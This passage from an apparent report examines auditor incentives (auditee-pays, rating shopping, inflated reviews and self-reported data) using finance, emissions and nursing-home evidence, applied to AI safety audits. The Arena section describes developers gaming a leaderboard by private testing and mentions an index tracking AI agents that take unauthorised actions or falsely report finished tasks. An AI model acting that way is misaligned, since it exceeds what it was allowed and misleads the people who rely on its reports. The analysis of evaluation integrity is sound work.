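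Hubbard later studied where drivers went two years after an inspection (*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, 2001). He estimated that drivers had a 70% chance of returning to the same garage if their car had passed, and a 54% chance if it had failed. He also calculated that failing one more vehicle a month would eventually cost a garage about $98 a month in inspection revenue, or $47 in profit. The state sent undercover officials with cars rigged to fail, but garages still had a strong commercial reason to be lenient.

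In ordinary car repair, the customer wants an honest diagnosis. Rasch and Waibel (2015) used data from a German motoring association's checks on garages and found that garages had more incentive to overcharge when they cared little about their reputation or were in financial trouble. Concern for reputation can therefore make garages more honest about repairs but less honest about exhaust fumes.

An AI developer that chooses its own auditor is in much the same position as the Californian driver. The developer's customers could change that by ignoring reports from lenient auditors, but some of them may prefer leniency too, as Scholl suspects.

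### How well the condition holds for AI safety

Suppose an auditor hides a serious weakness in a model, and the weakness has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If it does, there is a 50% chance that investigators trace the harm to the model, and then a 50% chance that someone can prove the auditor knew. Multiplying these invented figures gives an exposure probability, *d*, of only 2.5%. If exposure comes five years after the lie, the auditor keeps earning in the meantime, and the expected cost of the lie falls to 0.13 years' profit, or about seven weeks'.

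An auditor also cannot lose more than its whole business, worth nine years' profit in this example, whether the fault it hid spoiled some files or killed thousands of people. Fines could add to that loss, but Scholl points out that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000.

Readers may not know whom to blame, either. After an accident, the auditor can say that the developer withheld records, that it had only four days for the audit, or that the fault was outside the audit's scope. Any of these may be true. A dishonest auditor escapes if readers accept every excuse, but if they accept none, an honest auditor that misses a fault suffers as much as one that hides it. Lying is deterred only by how much it raises the auditor's risk of blame. If an honest auditor has a 2% chance of being blamed for a fault it missed, and lying raises that to 2.5%,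 the deterrent is the added 0.5 percentage points, a fifth of the full 2.5% risk.

The small number of developers weakens the incentive to report honestly. If the six companies behind the September 2026 pledge supplied all of an auditor's profit in equal shares, and an honest bad report led one of them to leave, the exposure probability would have to reach about 17% to keep the auditor honest. An auditor with plenty of other work, say in banking or medical software, would depend less on any one developer but might know less about AI.

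Concern for reputation can distort a report even without a bribe, if the auditor wants above all to be proved right. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Mariano in which a rating agency that doubts its own information, and knows that failures are very rare, ignores what it has found and repeats the general view. Suppose one AI system in a hundred is dangerous and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the test flags a system as dangerous, there is still a 92% chance that the system is safe. An auditor that cares only about its record will call it safe and usually be right, though readers would surely want to know about the 8% chance that it is dangerous.

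New auditors, a group that includes most AI assessors, may find it especially hard to stay honest. Jeon and Lovo found in earlier work that a patient, established agency can sustain truthful ratings, but a newcomer that must prove itself by a deadline cannot.

More hopefully, many safety failures are small and come to light quickly, as when a model deletes a customer's files or someone publishes a trick for getting past its safeguards. An auditor that gave 20 false assurances a year about such failures, each with a 5% chance of exposure, would have a 64% chance of being caught within the year. That risk should discourage habitual lying. It is less likely to stop an auditor that reports accurately on everything users can check but slants the one finding they can't, much as the agency in Mathis and colleagues' model builds up trust before it cheats.

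Contradictory findings by a rival are a stronger check because they can expose a false report before an accident does. Suppose a second auditor examines the same model and immediately exposes 30% of false reports. The expected cost of lying in the earlier example then rises from seven weeks' profit to about 2.8 years' profit. Even if the two auditors split the market and each has only half as much to lose, the cost is still 1.4 years of the original profit. Strausz favours a single certifier because every lie comes out in his model, so a second certifier only divides the profits. Where lies seldom come out, a second auditor strengthens the deterrent far more by exposing them than it weakens it by dividing the profits. Inspections by a public body could also raise the odds of exposure.

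But the rival must be able to see the same evidence. Anyone with access to a released model can test whether it gives instructions for making a weapon, but only an auditor inside the company can examine its security or an abandoned training run. A rival that hopes to work for the same developer also has a reason to keep quiet about what it finds.

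## What happens when the audited company chooses and pays its auditor?

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, an arrangement known as "auditee pays", the hope of further work can sway the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) list financial accounting, credit ratings, food safety, timber and carbon offsets among the markets that work this way in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In Gujarat, India, where they ran an experiment, factories could often buy a pollution audit for less than it cost to take the readings.

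A company can get a better verdict than it deserves in two ways. The first is pressure, where the auditor softens its report to keep the client. The second is selection, where the company hires the most lenient auditor it can find, or collects several verdicts and publishes only the best, a practice known as rating shopping. Selection can inflate verdicts even if every auditor is honest, while pressure works only on an auditor that is willing to misreport.

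### Inflated ratings from honest raters

Suppose three evaluators score the safety of the same AI model, whose true score is 60. All three are honest and right on average, but each makes a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of their scores fall between 50 and 70. The developer publishes the highest of the three.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the published score will average 68.5. The highest of three draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, so the highest of three scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the truth. It falls below the truth only if all three evaluators score too low, which happens one time in eight. The highest of two scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high, and the highest of five is 1.16 too high.

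Pass marks are just as vulnerable to repeated evaluation. If the pass mark is 70, this model has a 16% chance of passing one evaluation, a 40% chance of passing at least one of three, and an 82% chance of passing at least one of ten.

A reader who knew that the developer had asked three evaluators could subtract 8.5 points from the published score and be right on average. Hiding the other scores would still make the estimate less precise, because the corrected score would have a standard error of 7.5 points, compared with 5.8 for the average of all three. Usually the reader doesn't know how many evaluators the developer asked.

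A developer gains less from shopping for an evaluator when evaluators make the same mistakes. If they use similar tests and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the highest of three scores is 6 points too high on average. The gain is larger when evaluators disagree widely. If their scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest of three is 17 points too high on average.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, based a theory of credit ratings on this effect. In their model, rating agencies report truthfully, but investors don't account for the issuer, the company selling the debt, choosing which ratings to show them. Ratings of a simple bond are so similar that an issuer gains little from seeking another. Ratings of a complicated security vary more, so issuers shop around more, which pushes published ratings up. Evaluators have no agreed method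 for testing AI safety, so their results for a single model may well vary more than ratings of an ordinary bond.

A company can also make a favourable verdict more likely before any testing begins, by choosing an auditor known to be lenient. Suppose 50 companies use strict auditors and 50 use lenient ones, and every year a fifth of the strict auditors' clients switch to lenient ones. After five years, the strict auditors have about 16 clients left. Verdicts across the market are more favourable on average, although no auditor has changed its standards.

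### When a fee is enough to buy a good rating

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models both an issuer's choice of which ratings to publish and the pressure that choice puts on rating agencies. An agency investigates an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad, then shows the issuer a proposed rating. The agency collects its fee only if the issuer publishes the rating. No issuer will pay for a bad rating, so an agency that finds a problem and reports it earns nothing.

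If the agency instead gives a good rating and the investment defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore its ratings from then on. Let *e* be the chance that the agency's finding is correct, *p* the chance that a bad investment defaults, and *R* the value of the agency's future business. A lie costs the agency *epR* on average, and it lies whenever the fee is higher than that. This is the same reputation condition as before, with an ordinary fee in place of a bribe. If *e* is 90%, *p* is 20% and *R* is $100 million, the agency lies for any fee above $18 million.

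The more investors take ratings at face value, the more the agency can charge and the stronger its temptation to lie. Bolton and colleagues have in mind investors such as pension fund managers, whose pay depends little on how the investments turn out. Booms are especially dangerous because investors are more trusting and defaults are rarer. If *p* falls to 5% in the example, the cost of a lie drops from $18 million to $4.5 million.

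Bolton and colleagues find that adding a second rating agency often does harm, even though two ratings contain more information than one, because the issuer can choose to buy only the ratings it likes. If agencies are honest and 90% accurate, a bad investment has a 10% chance of a good rating from one agency, but a 19% chance of a good rating from at least one of two.

The model also shows why pressure and selection need different remedies. If issuers have to pay before they see the rating, the agency earns the same whatever it finds and has no reason to inflate the rating. But issuers can still withhold bad ratings, so Bolton and colleagues would also make agencies disclose every rating they produce. They add that an agency paid upfront may put less effort into rating accurately.

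### Structured debt before the 2008 crisis

The best-known failure of the auditee-pays model involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans, bonds or mortgage securities and divides the income into slices. Holders of the safest slice are paid first, while holders of the lowest slices absorb the first losses. The bank arranging a CDO wants as much of it as possible to be rated AAA, the top grade, because investors accept a lower return on AAA debt.

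In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three major rating agencies. They compared the maximum size of the AAA slice under the agency's computer model with the size the agency actually approved, and found a correlation of only 0.49. When the agency departed from its model, it enlarged the AAA slice 84% of the time, and the average departure added 12.1% of the whole deal to the slice.

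The agency increased the AAA slices most for the weakest CDOs. Among the 20% of CDOs with the smallest AAA slices under the model, those slices averaged 42.6% of the deal, and the agency raised the average to 69.4%. It added almost nothing for the 20% with the largest slices.

Griffin and Tang found that the rating agency's adjustments to its model's results were not explained by good reasons for overruling the model, such as an unusually experienced collateral manager or an insurer covering some of the losses. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later. In addition, the agency had mostly applied its AA default standard to slices that it rated AAA. After accounting for both the adjustments and the looser standard, the published version of the study, Griffin and Tang (2012), puts the average AAA slice's protection against losses at the level of a BBB rating, three letter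 grades lower.

These errors favored the issuers, but they do not by themselves establish a motive. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) tested whether issuers' selection among ratings could alone explain the pattern. If agencies keep to their standards and issuers shop for the best rating, slices rated AAA by two agencies should be safer than those with only one rating, because some issuers with a single rating will have hidden a worse one. But among 2,790 CDOs, AAA slices rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) lost more than those rated by only one. Issuers also rarely went without the second rating. Of the AAA debt rated by at least one of the two agencies, 84.7% was rated by both.

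The researchers could see both Moody's and S&P's assumptions for 716 CDOs. The agencies often disagreed considerably about how risky the underlying loans were, yet they usually ended up with AAA slices of the same size because the stricter agency adjusted towards the more generous view. Where Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P typically approved about 7% more than its own model allowed. Moody's adjusted about half as much when S&P had the more lenient assumptions. Later, the agency that had originally thought the loans riskier downgraded the CDO further, as if returning to its first opinion.

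This is good evidence of pressure, but the pressure was effective because issuers could choose another agency. Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed a ratings team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he was able to refuse only one especially questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. An issuer may rarely need to switch agencies if every agency knows the issuer could.

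### What changed when issuers began to pay

CDOs were new and complicated, so their ratings might have been poor whoever paid for them. Corporate bond ratings from the 1970s provide a cleaner test, because Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 while S&P charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

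While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. Since Moody's had rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the bond market cannot explain the change. The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. It occurred only on bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, either because the bond probably brought higher fees or because the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

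However, higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) revisits the two agencies' switches and finds that, once an agency charged issuers, it became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that charged investors. More optimistic ratings from agencies that issuers paid also predicted higher future profits. The study attributes this to the additional private information an agency gets through a contract with the issuer. If so, S&P may have raised some ratings because it had learned something good about the companies.

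Both explanations could be partly right. The issuers that paid the highest fees may also have been the most willing to share their financial records. If so, we could not tell from the higher ratings on their bonds whether S&P was better informed or more eager to please.

### Fitch joins the competition

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened to Moody's and S&P as a third agency, Fitch, grew. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others. Its average share rose from 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in the early 2000s in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. This variation let Becker and Milbourn compare industries while controlling for trends that affected all of them.

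The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch gained market share. In the basic comparison, a 14-percentage-point rise in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade (such as from A− to A) for about one company in five. When the researchers followed the same companies over time, the figure was about one in nine.

The ratings also became less informative. Agencies divide companies into investment grade, which they consider fairly safe, and speculative grade. In industries where Fitch had a small share, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share. Companies' accounts predicted defaults as well as before, so the change was not simply due to defaults becoming harder to foresee.

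Selection cannot easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid. An issuer could add a Fitch rating but could not drop the other two. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition most likely reduced the future profits from a good reputation and so gave the older agencies less reason to protect theirs.

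Researchers still dispute whether Fitch caused the decline, since Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings would have risen anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) repeats the analysis with further controls for differences between industries and finds no sign that competition inflated ratings. For government debt from 2000 to 2016, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that Moody's and S&P's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

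Competition even seems to have improved ratings in one market. Becker and Milbourn cite a study which found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P began to compete with A.M. Best, until then the only agency. A second agency adds a lot of information when there was only one before, but a third may increase the temptation to inflate ratings more than it adds information.

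### Exhaust tests and factory inspections

Competition seems to make garages more lenient in vehicle emissions testing. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which suggests they were lenient because drivers could easily go elsewhere.

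Garages could not compete freely on price because the rules limited what they could charge, so they had more reason to compete on leniency. New garages seem to have used lenient testing to win their first customers. This is a worrying precedent for AI auditing because new auditors also need to win their first clients.

Factory labour audits allow a more direct comparison, because the factory pays for some and other parties pay for the rest. Clothing and electronics brands use these audits to find out whether their suppliers employ children, lock fire exits or underpay workers. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of them in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid.

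Audit teams also reported fewer violations when a member had been to the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. Returning auditors might have grown friendly with the managers, or the factory might have fixed the problems they found last time. An inexperienced team probably misses more. Changing who pays would therefore leave other causes of favourable reports in place.

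Who paid for each audit was not random, so factories that paid for their own may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, this result and the emissions tests together make it unlikely that the problem is limited to finance.

### The case for letting the audited company pay

The main advantage of having the audited company pay is that it brings in money, which may help explain why the arrangement survives in so many markets. Everyone who relies on a report benefits from it, but each reader would rather let someone else pay, which economists call free riding. Rating agencies originally charged investors, then switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s. The switch coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which let one subscriber share a rating with many people who had not paid. A published safety report is even easier to copy. Unlike its readers,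 the developer cannot easily get the benefit of a good report without paying for it.

An auditor can also get better access when the audited company pays it. Becker and Milbourn note that rating agencies take a company's private information into account only when the company pays them. The link between payment and access is weaker for AI, because a developer could open its records to an auditor that someone else pays. But no auditor can examine internal systems without the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access.

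A rating agency funded by investors' subscriptions could also face pressure to avoid downgrades. An investor who already owns a bond may dislike a downgrade as much as the issuer does, because it lowers the bond's value.

Rating agencies that charge investors do not have a clearly better record than those that charge issuers. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared corporate bond ratings from Egan-Jones, which charges investors, with those from the three large agencies that charge issuers. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and at best equally accurate. They conclude that neither payment model produces stricter or more accurate ratings than the other. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts the ample evidence of rating shopping and inflation, but argues that removing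 the motive to inflate would not by itself make ratings accurate. An agency without that motive may still have no particular incentive to do careful work.

In defense of the rating agencies, the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, points out that higher ratings went with fewer defaults over ten years, even in mortgage securities and CDOs. The ratings therefore put investments in roughly the right order, but that order would be the same if an agency raised every grade by one step. Rules for banks and pension funds depend on what each grade means, so a bank could hold too little capital even if the ranking was correct. Similarly, if the pass mark for an AI safety certificate is too low, safer models may still score higher, but some dangerous ones will pass.

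### When auditee pays can work

Letting a company choose and pay its auditor works best when the company cannot hide a bad verdict. Issuers of American corporate bonds could not hide one, because listed companies have to publish detailed accounts, and Moody's and S&P could use these to publish a rating whether the issuer wanted it or not. Issuers of structured debt could stop an agency from rating it by withholding the information. An AI developer can likewise withhold everything except the released model. A company can also leave a finished audit unpublished, as some New York employers did with bias audits they had paid for of their hiring software.

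Readers also need a way to find out fairly soon whether verdicts were right. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with stock analysts, whose accuracy seems to improve with competition. Analysts make short-term forecasts that investors can soon check, and their income comes indirectly from investors rather than from the companies they write about. Many bonds fall due ten or twenty years after their first rating. An AI auditor's verdict on whether a model leaks customer data might be quick to check, like a stock forecast, but its verdict on whether the model could help cause a catastrophe is more like a rating on a very long bond.

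An auditor also depends more on each client when it has few of them. Bolton and colleagues cite US Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that 12 banks accounted for 80% of the rating agencies' business in a sample of deals backed by subprime mortgages. Other researchers found that large issuers of structured debt got more favourable ratings. There are even fewer leading AI developers, so each would have at least as much power over a specialised auditor as those banks had over the rating agencies.

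Finally, the company that pays must have something to lose if the verdict is wrong. A firm that makes electric heaters pays the laboratory that certifies them, but it may face a lawsuit and an expensive recall if a certified heater burns down a house, so it has some reason to want a test that finds the fault first. A driver has much less reason to want an accurate exhaust test, because the pollution mostly affects other people. Similarly, AI developers have more reason to want accurate audits for faults that hurt their own customers than for harm that falls on strangers or that nobody can trace.

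Having the audited company pay its auditor may therefore work tolerably well for audits of reliability or data protection, but it is much less suitable for judging catastrophic risk. Scholl expects private verifiers to compete for AI developers' business on speed and cost, while applying only the minimum rules that governments set. The history of CDO ratings supports that concern. Rating agencies that insisted on stricter standards would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for lax ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

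## Why do published scores rise when nobody is bribed?

Scores can also rise when the rater earns nothing from the party it rates. Online reviews of freelancers, for example, have become steadily more generous. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines a large online labour market where employers hire people for remote jobs such as programming and data entry, then rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in all four other online marketplaces for which the paper has data.

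### Kindness and falling standards

To test whether freelancers had simply got better, Filippas and colleagues compared public scores with private feedback from employers. The platform had collected this feedback for a time, promising that neither the freelancer nor other employers would see it. From mid-2014 to early 2015, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly. About 15% of employers said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the person again, but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who privately answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave more than four stars. Hardly anyone praised a freelancer in private and criticised them in public.

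As another check, the researchers trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the written comments, then applied it to later reviews. By early 2016 the average rating had risen from 3.96 to 4.86, but by the early standards similar comments would have averaged only 4.25, so about two thirds of the rise was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Written praise inflates too (one employer praised "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development"), so even this may understate the problem.

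Filippas and colleagues attribute the rise to the fact that a bad review reduces a freelancer's future earnings and the employer feels part of that loss, perhaps as guilt or as an angry message. To illustrate their model with invented numbers, suppose half of all freelancers are good and succeed at 80% of jobs, while the other half succeed at 20%. A successful job is worth $100, and employers pay what they expect the work to be worth based on the freelancer's latest review. If every review is honest, a freelancer earns $68 for the next job after a good review and $32 after a bad one, so a bad review costs $36. If each employer feels a quarter of that loss, $9, but values telling the truth at $6, employers will start giving good reviews for failed jobs.

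As more employers give failed jobs good reviews, a good review means less, and freelancers who have one earn less. The share of false reviews stops rising when half of the failed jobs get an honest review. At that point a good review brings a freelancer $56 and a bad one $32. An employer feels a quarter of the $24 difference, which is $6, the same amount that honesty is worth to them. The share of good reviews has risen from 50% to 75%, although the freelancers are no better than before, and the chance that a freelancer with a good review is good has dropped from 80% to 60%.

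In this two-grade version, inflation limits itself, because a bad review does less harm as good ones lose their meaning. Standards can slide further on a five-star scale. When nearly everybody has five stars, four stars becomes a bad mark, and raters who don't want to do harm stop giving it. Criticism can be very harmful when it is rare. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) cites a finding that an eBay seller's first negative review turned weekly sales growth of 5% into a decline of 8%.

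In March 2015 the labour platform began publishing each freelancer's average private score, which let the researchers test their explanation. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so freelancers could not tell who had given which. Private scores began to rise at once, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. The average gap between the scores and what the comments predicted widened by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale. That is a small change, but the gap was still growing months later. Batching the ratings should have reassured employers who feared only retaliation, so a reluctance to hurt people seems the better explanation. Filippas and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that freelancers began telling employers how much the private score now mattered.

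They expect less inflation where the rater and the rated have no personal dealings, as with film reviews or health inspections. An AI safety audit looks more like a health inspection than a freelance job, but the field is small and many people in it know one another. An auditor may therefore be uncomfortable writing a harsh report even if no future contract depends on it.

### Retaliation and silence

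Fear of retaliation affects ratings more where the rated party can punish the rater. Sellers on eBay could once respond to a bad review by giving the buyer a bad review. After eBay stopped this, its ratings became more informative and buyers became more satisfied, according to a study by Klein and colleagues that Filippas and colleagues cite.

Airbnb, where guests and hosts review each other, tried a different remedy. Before 2014 it published each review as soon as it arrived, so whoever wrote second could reward or punish the first reviewer, as Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* explains. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, studied a large experiment in which Airbnb hid each review until both sides had written one or two weeks had passed since checkout. People wrote more reviews and used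 them less to reward or punish each other. But most of the generosity remained, as Filippas and colleagues report that the share of five-star ratings fell by only 1.2%. Fradkin later wrote, in Platform Papers' *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, that even with large samples the team could not detect an effect on market outcomes.

Scores also rise because dissatisfied customers often say nothing. On eBay, the median seller has 100% positive feedback, and even a seller at the tenth percentile has 98.21%. These percentages leave out buyers who give no feedback, so Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing a seller's positive reviews by all its sales. Chicago Booth gives the example of two sellers who each have 99 positive reviews and one negative, one with 120 sales and the other with 150. Both score 99% on the usual measure, but on the new one the first scores 82.5% and the second 66%.

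This measure counts silence against the seller in the score itself, whereas the unravelling argument relies on readers to draw their own conclusions from silence. It can be unfair, since a seller whose customers are busy looks like one whose customers are unhappy. A platform can also try to get reviews from customers who haven't left one. Airbnb offered such guests an incentive, and the reviews it got this way were more negative than the rest, but they were also less closely related to quality, and guests ended up with worse matches.

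### Fake reviews

Some praise comes from sellers themselves. Filippas and colleagues describe how Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier looked for fake hotel reviews by comparing two travel websites. Only customers could review a hotel on Expedia, while anyone could do so on TripAdvisor. If a hotel's reviews differ between the sites in a way that would help its owner or a competitor, some of the TripAdvisor reviews may be fake. The comparison is useful because nobody has to recognise a fake by reading it.

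Luca and Zervas studied restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had marked as suspicious. These reviews became more common over time, and restaurants used them to raise their own scores and lower their competitors'. The evidence depends on Yelp's filter, which must miss some fake reviews and flag some honest ones.

The online labour market had stronger protection. Only an employer who had hired the freelancer could leave a review, and the platform weighted each rating by the value of the job, so a cheap sham contract would barely move the average. Limiting reviews to customers would work badly for AI safety, because a person harmed by someone else's use of a model may know more about its faults than the company that paid for it.

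### Nursing homes that supplied their own figures

A company can raise its score more easily if it supplies the data. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older people, rates nursing homes from one to five stars. Brookings (2016) cites a study that found one-star homes lost 8% of their market share after the ratings came out, while five-star homes gained more than 6%.

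Independent inspectors visited each home, and their findings set its initial rating. CMS then adjusted that rating using staffing and quality-of-care measures, both of which the homes reported themselves. Brookings faulted the agency for having no system of audits to detect or deter exaggeration.

In *Winning at All Costs* (2018), Han, Yaraghi and Gopal looked for inflated ratings among 1,219 Californian nursing homes, using ratings from 2009 to 2013, financial records and patients' complaints. According to NIHCM Foundation's *Do Nursing Homes Inflate Their Medicare Star Ratings* (2017), they first used cautious criteria to pick out homes that showed no sign of inflation. They then used a statistical model based on those homes to predict the highest rating each of the others could have earned, and flagged any home whose actual rating was higher.

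HealthExec's *How nursing homes may be gaming Medicare star ratings* reports that researchers concluded between 6% and 8.5% of nursing homes had inflated their self-reported figures. UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings* reports that the problem was worse among larger and for-profit homes. The self-reported measures also had little correlation with inspection results, either at the time or later. The weak correlation is suspicious but not conclusive, because inspections and staffing records measure different things.

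The estimate depends on how well the model captures quality. The model could wrongly flag a home that was good in some way the data didn't record, and it would miss a home that exaggerated only a little. UConn Today describes the estimate as a minimum.

Even a small share of inflated reports can mislead many readers if most of those reports receive top ratings. Suppose 20 of every 100 nursing homes have five stars, and 7 of those 20 got them by exaggerating. A family that picks a five-star home at random then has a 35% chance of choosing one that did not earn its rating. In 2018, CMS began to base its staffing ratings on payroll data, which it can audit.

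### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

A developer can inflate its score without exaggerating any result by choosing which results to publish. For example, it can hire three honest evaluators and publish only the highest score. The best-known case in AI is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. The website shows visitors answers from two anonymous models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time. The votes measure what people prefer and reveal little about safety, but selective publication could easily inflate safety scores too.

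Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million contests and 243 models on Chatbot Arena. They found that a few large companies had tested many versions of their models there privately and could then publish only the best result. Meta tested as many as 27 versions privately in one month before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer that also competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this interest.

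In Singh and colleagues' simulation, private testing could add 100 points or more to a model's score. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to raise a model's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 52%. It added that the advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

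The size of the advantage depends on how much scores vary by chance. The highest of ten random scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, so an advantage of 100 points would need a standard deviation of about 65. When the researchers entered the same model twice, it scored 1069 and 1054. Arena pointed out that the difference was within the margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points. If those are ordinary 95% margins, the standard deviation is between 10 and 14. With a standard deviation of 12, the best of 27 identical models would score about 24 points too high. If each had received 1,000 votes and the winner then got 3,000 more, its overall score would be only about 6 points too high. For the part of the advantage that comes from luck, Arena's estimate looks closer to the truth.

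But the versions a developer tests differ, and one may suit Arena's voters especially well. Fresh votes will then confirm its lead instead of removing it. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues see a risk of overfitting, where a model gets better at the test without getting better at anything else. They found that training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters.

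Llama 4 was the critics' clearest example. Meta had entered an experimental version that it had customised to appeal to human voters. The operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They also added the downloadable version to the site.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. But a company that can afford to train only two versions gains little from having the same right as others to submit 27.

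The rules have changed since, though more to prevent another Llama 4 than to stop selective publication. Under the version of April 30, 2026, a developer that offers a model on Arena shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and the score will be published whatever it is. The *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, when the company was still called LMArena, contained neither rule. Both policies treat a score from private testing as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Developers may still test several unreleased versions of a model, see the results in private and withdraw the ones they don't like. Singh and colleagues had called for every result to be published permanently and for a strict limit on private tests, such as three versions at a time.

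The leaderboard has become a business that sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. In January, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers it worked with, and said its paid evaluations brought in more than $30 million a year. By June the figure had reached $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). This gives Arena the same motive to please developers as any auditor they pay, although it is not evidence that payment has changed a ranking.

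Arena has also moved closer to measuring safety with its Alignment Index, which tracks how often AI agents take unauthorised actions or falsely report that they have finished a task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records the index's launch on October 8, 2026, and explains revisions to older measures. One older measure had given models credit for correcting a mistake after a user complained, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Arena changed the formula in September to reward getting things right the first time. Without such a log, readers could mistake a change of formula for a change in the models.

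### What the remedies cost

Private feedback is more candid, but Filippas and colleagues argue that people inflate a rating once they know it affects the person rated. An AI evaluator could give frank scores to a regulator and publish only a short verdict, but the public would have to trust the regulator to act on what it learned. The evaluator might also soften its private scores if the regulator could use them to block a release.

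Relative scores prevent everyone from getting top marks. The US Army, for example, lets senior officers rate no more than half of those they assess as "most qualified". Such limits are harder to apply when customers meet sellers one at a time. They also suit safety badly, because half of AI developers would still be above average if all were careless, and none would get a better grade if all improved. A gentler approach is to change the words on the scale. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* reports a live test in an online labour market, in which a scale with more levels of praise produced more informative ratings. Raters may gradually inflate the new words as well, though, and Filippas and colleagues expect that adding a higher top score would help only for a while.

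Audits of self-reported data address the nursing-home problem directly, but they cost money and burden honest homes. Checking only a sample of homes is cheaper but requires heavier penalties. If auditors check one home in 20 and always recognise a false figure, the penalty must exceed $200,000 to deter a home that gains $10,000 by exaggerating. Homes may also start to exaggerate whatever the auditors don't check.

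Publishing every attempt would end selective publication on a leaderboard, but it could backfire for safety tests. Developers should test unfinished models early and often, and they may do less of this with outside evaluators if every failure becomes public. An evaluator could instead publish the number of attempts and run a fresh test on the version the developer releases. This requires a second evaluation, but it removes the advantage of a lucky earlier score, and new questions make it harder to tune a model to the test. However, the evaluator can count only the attempts it sees, and a developer with a good copy of the test can practice on it privately.

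## Do professional certificates identify the safer organisations and the better auditors?

Certification is pass or fail against a written standard, so it has no star ratings that can creep up over time. But the certifier decides how demanding the standard is and how thoroughly to check compliance, and it may gain little from being strict about either. In some schemes, certified organisations have turned out worse than uncertified ones.

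### What a certificate can do

A certificate required by law sets a minimum standard, as a licence does for surgeons. A voluntary certificate can help buyers find better sellers if good sellers can get it more easily than bad ones.

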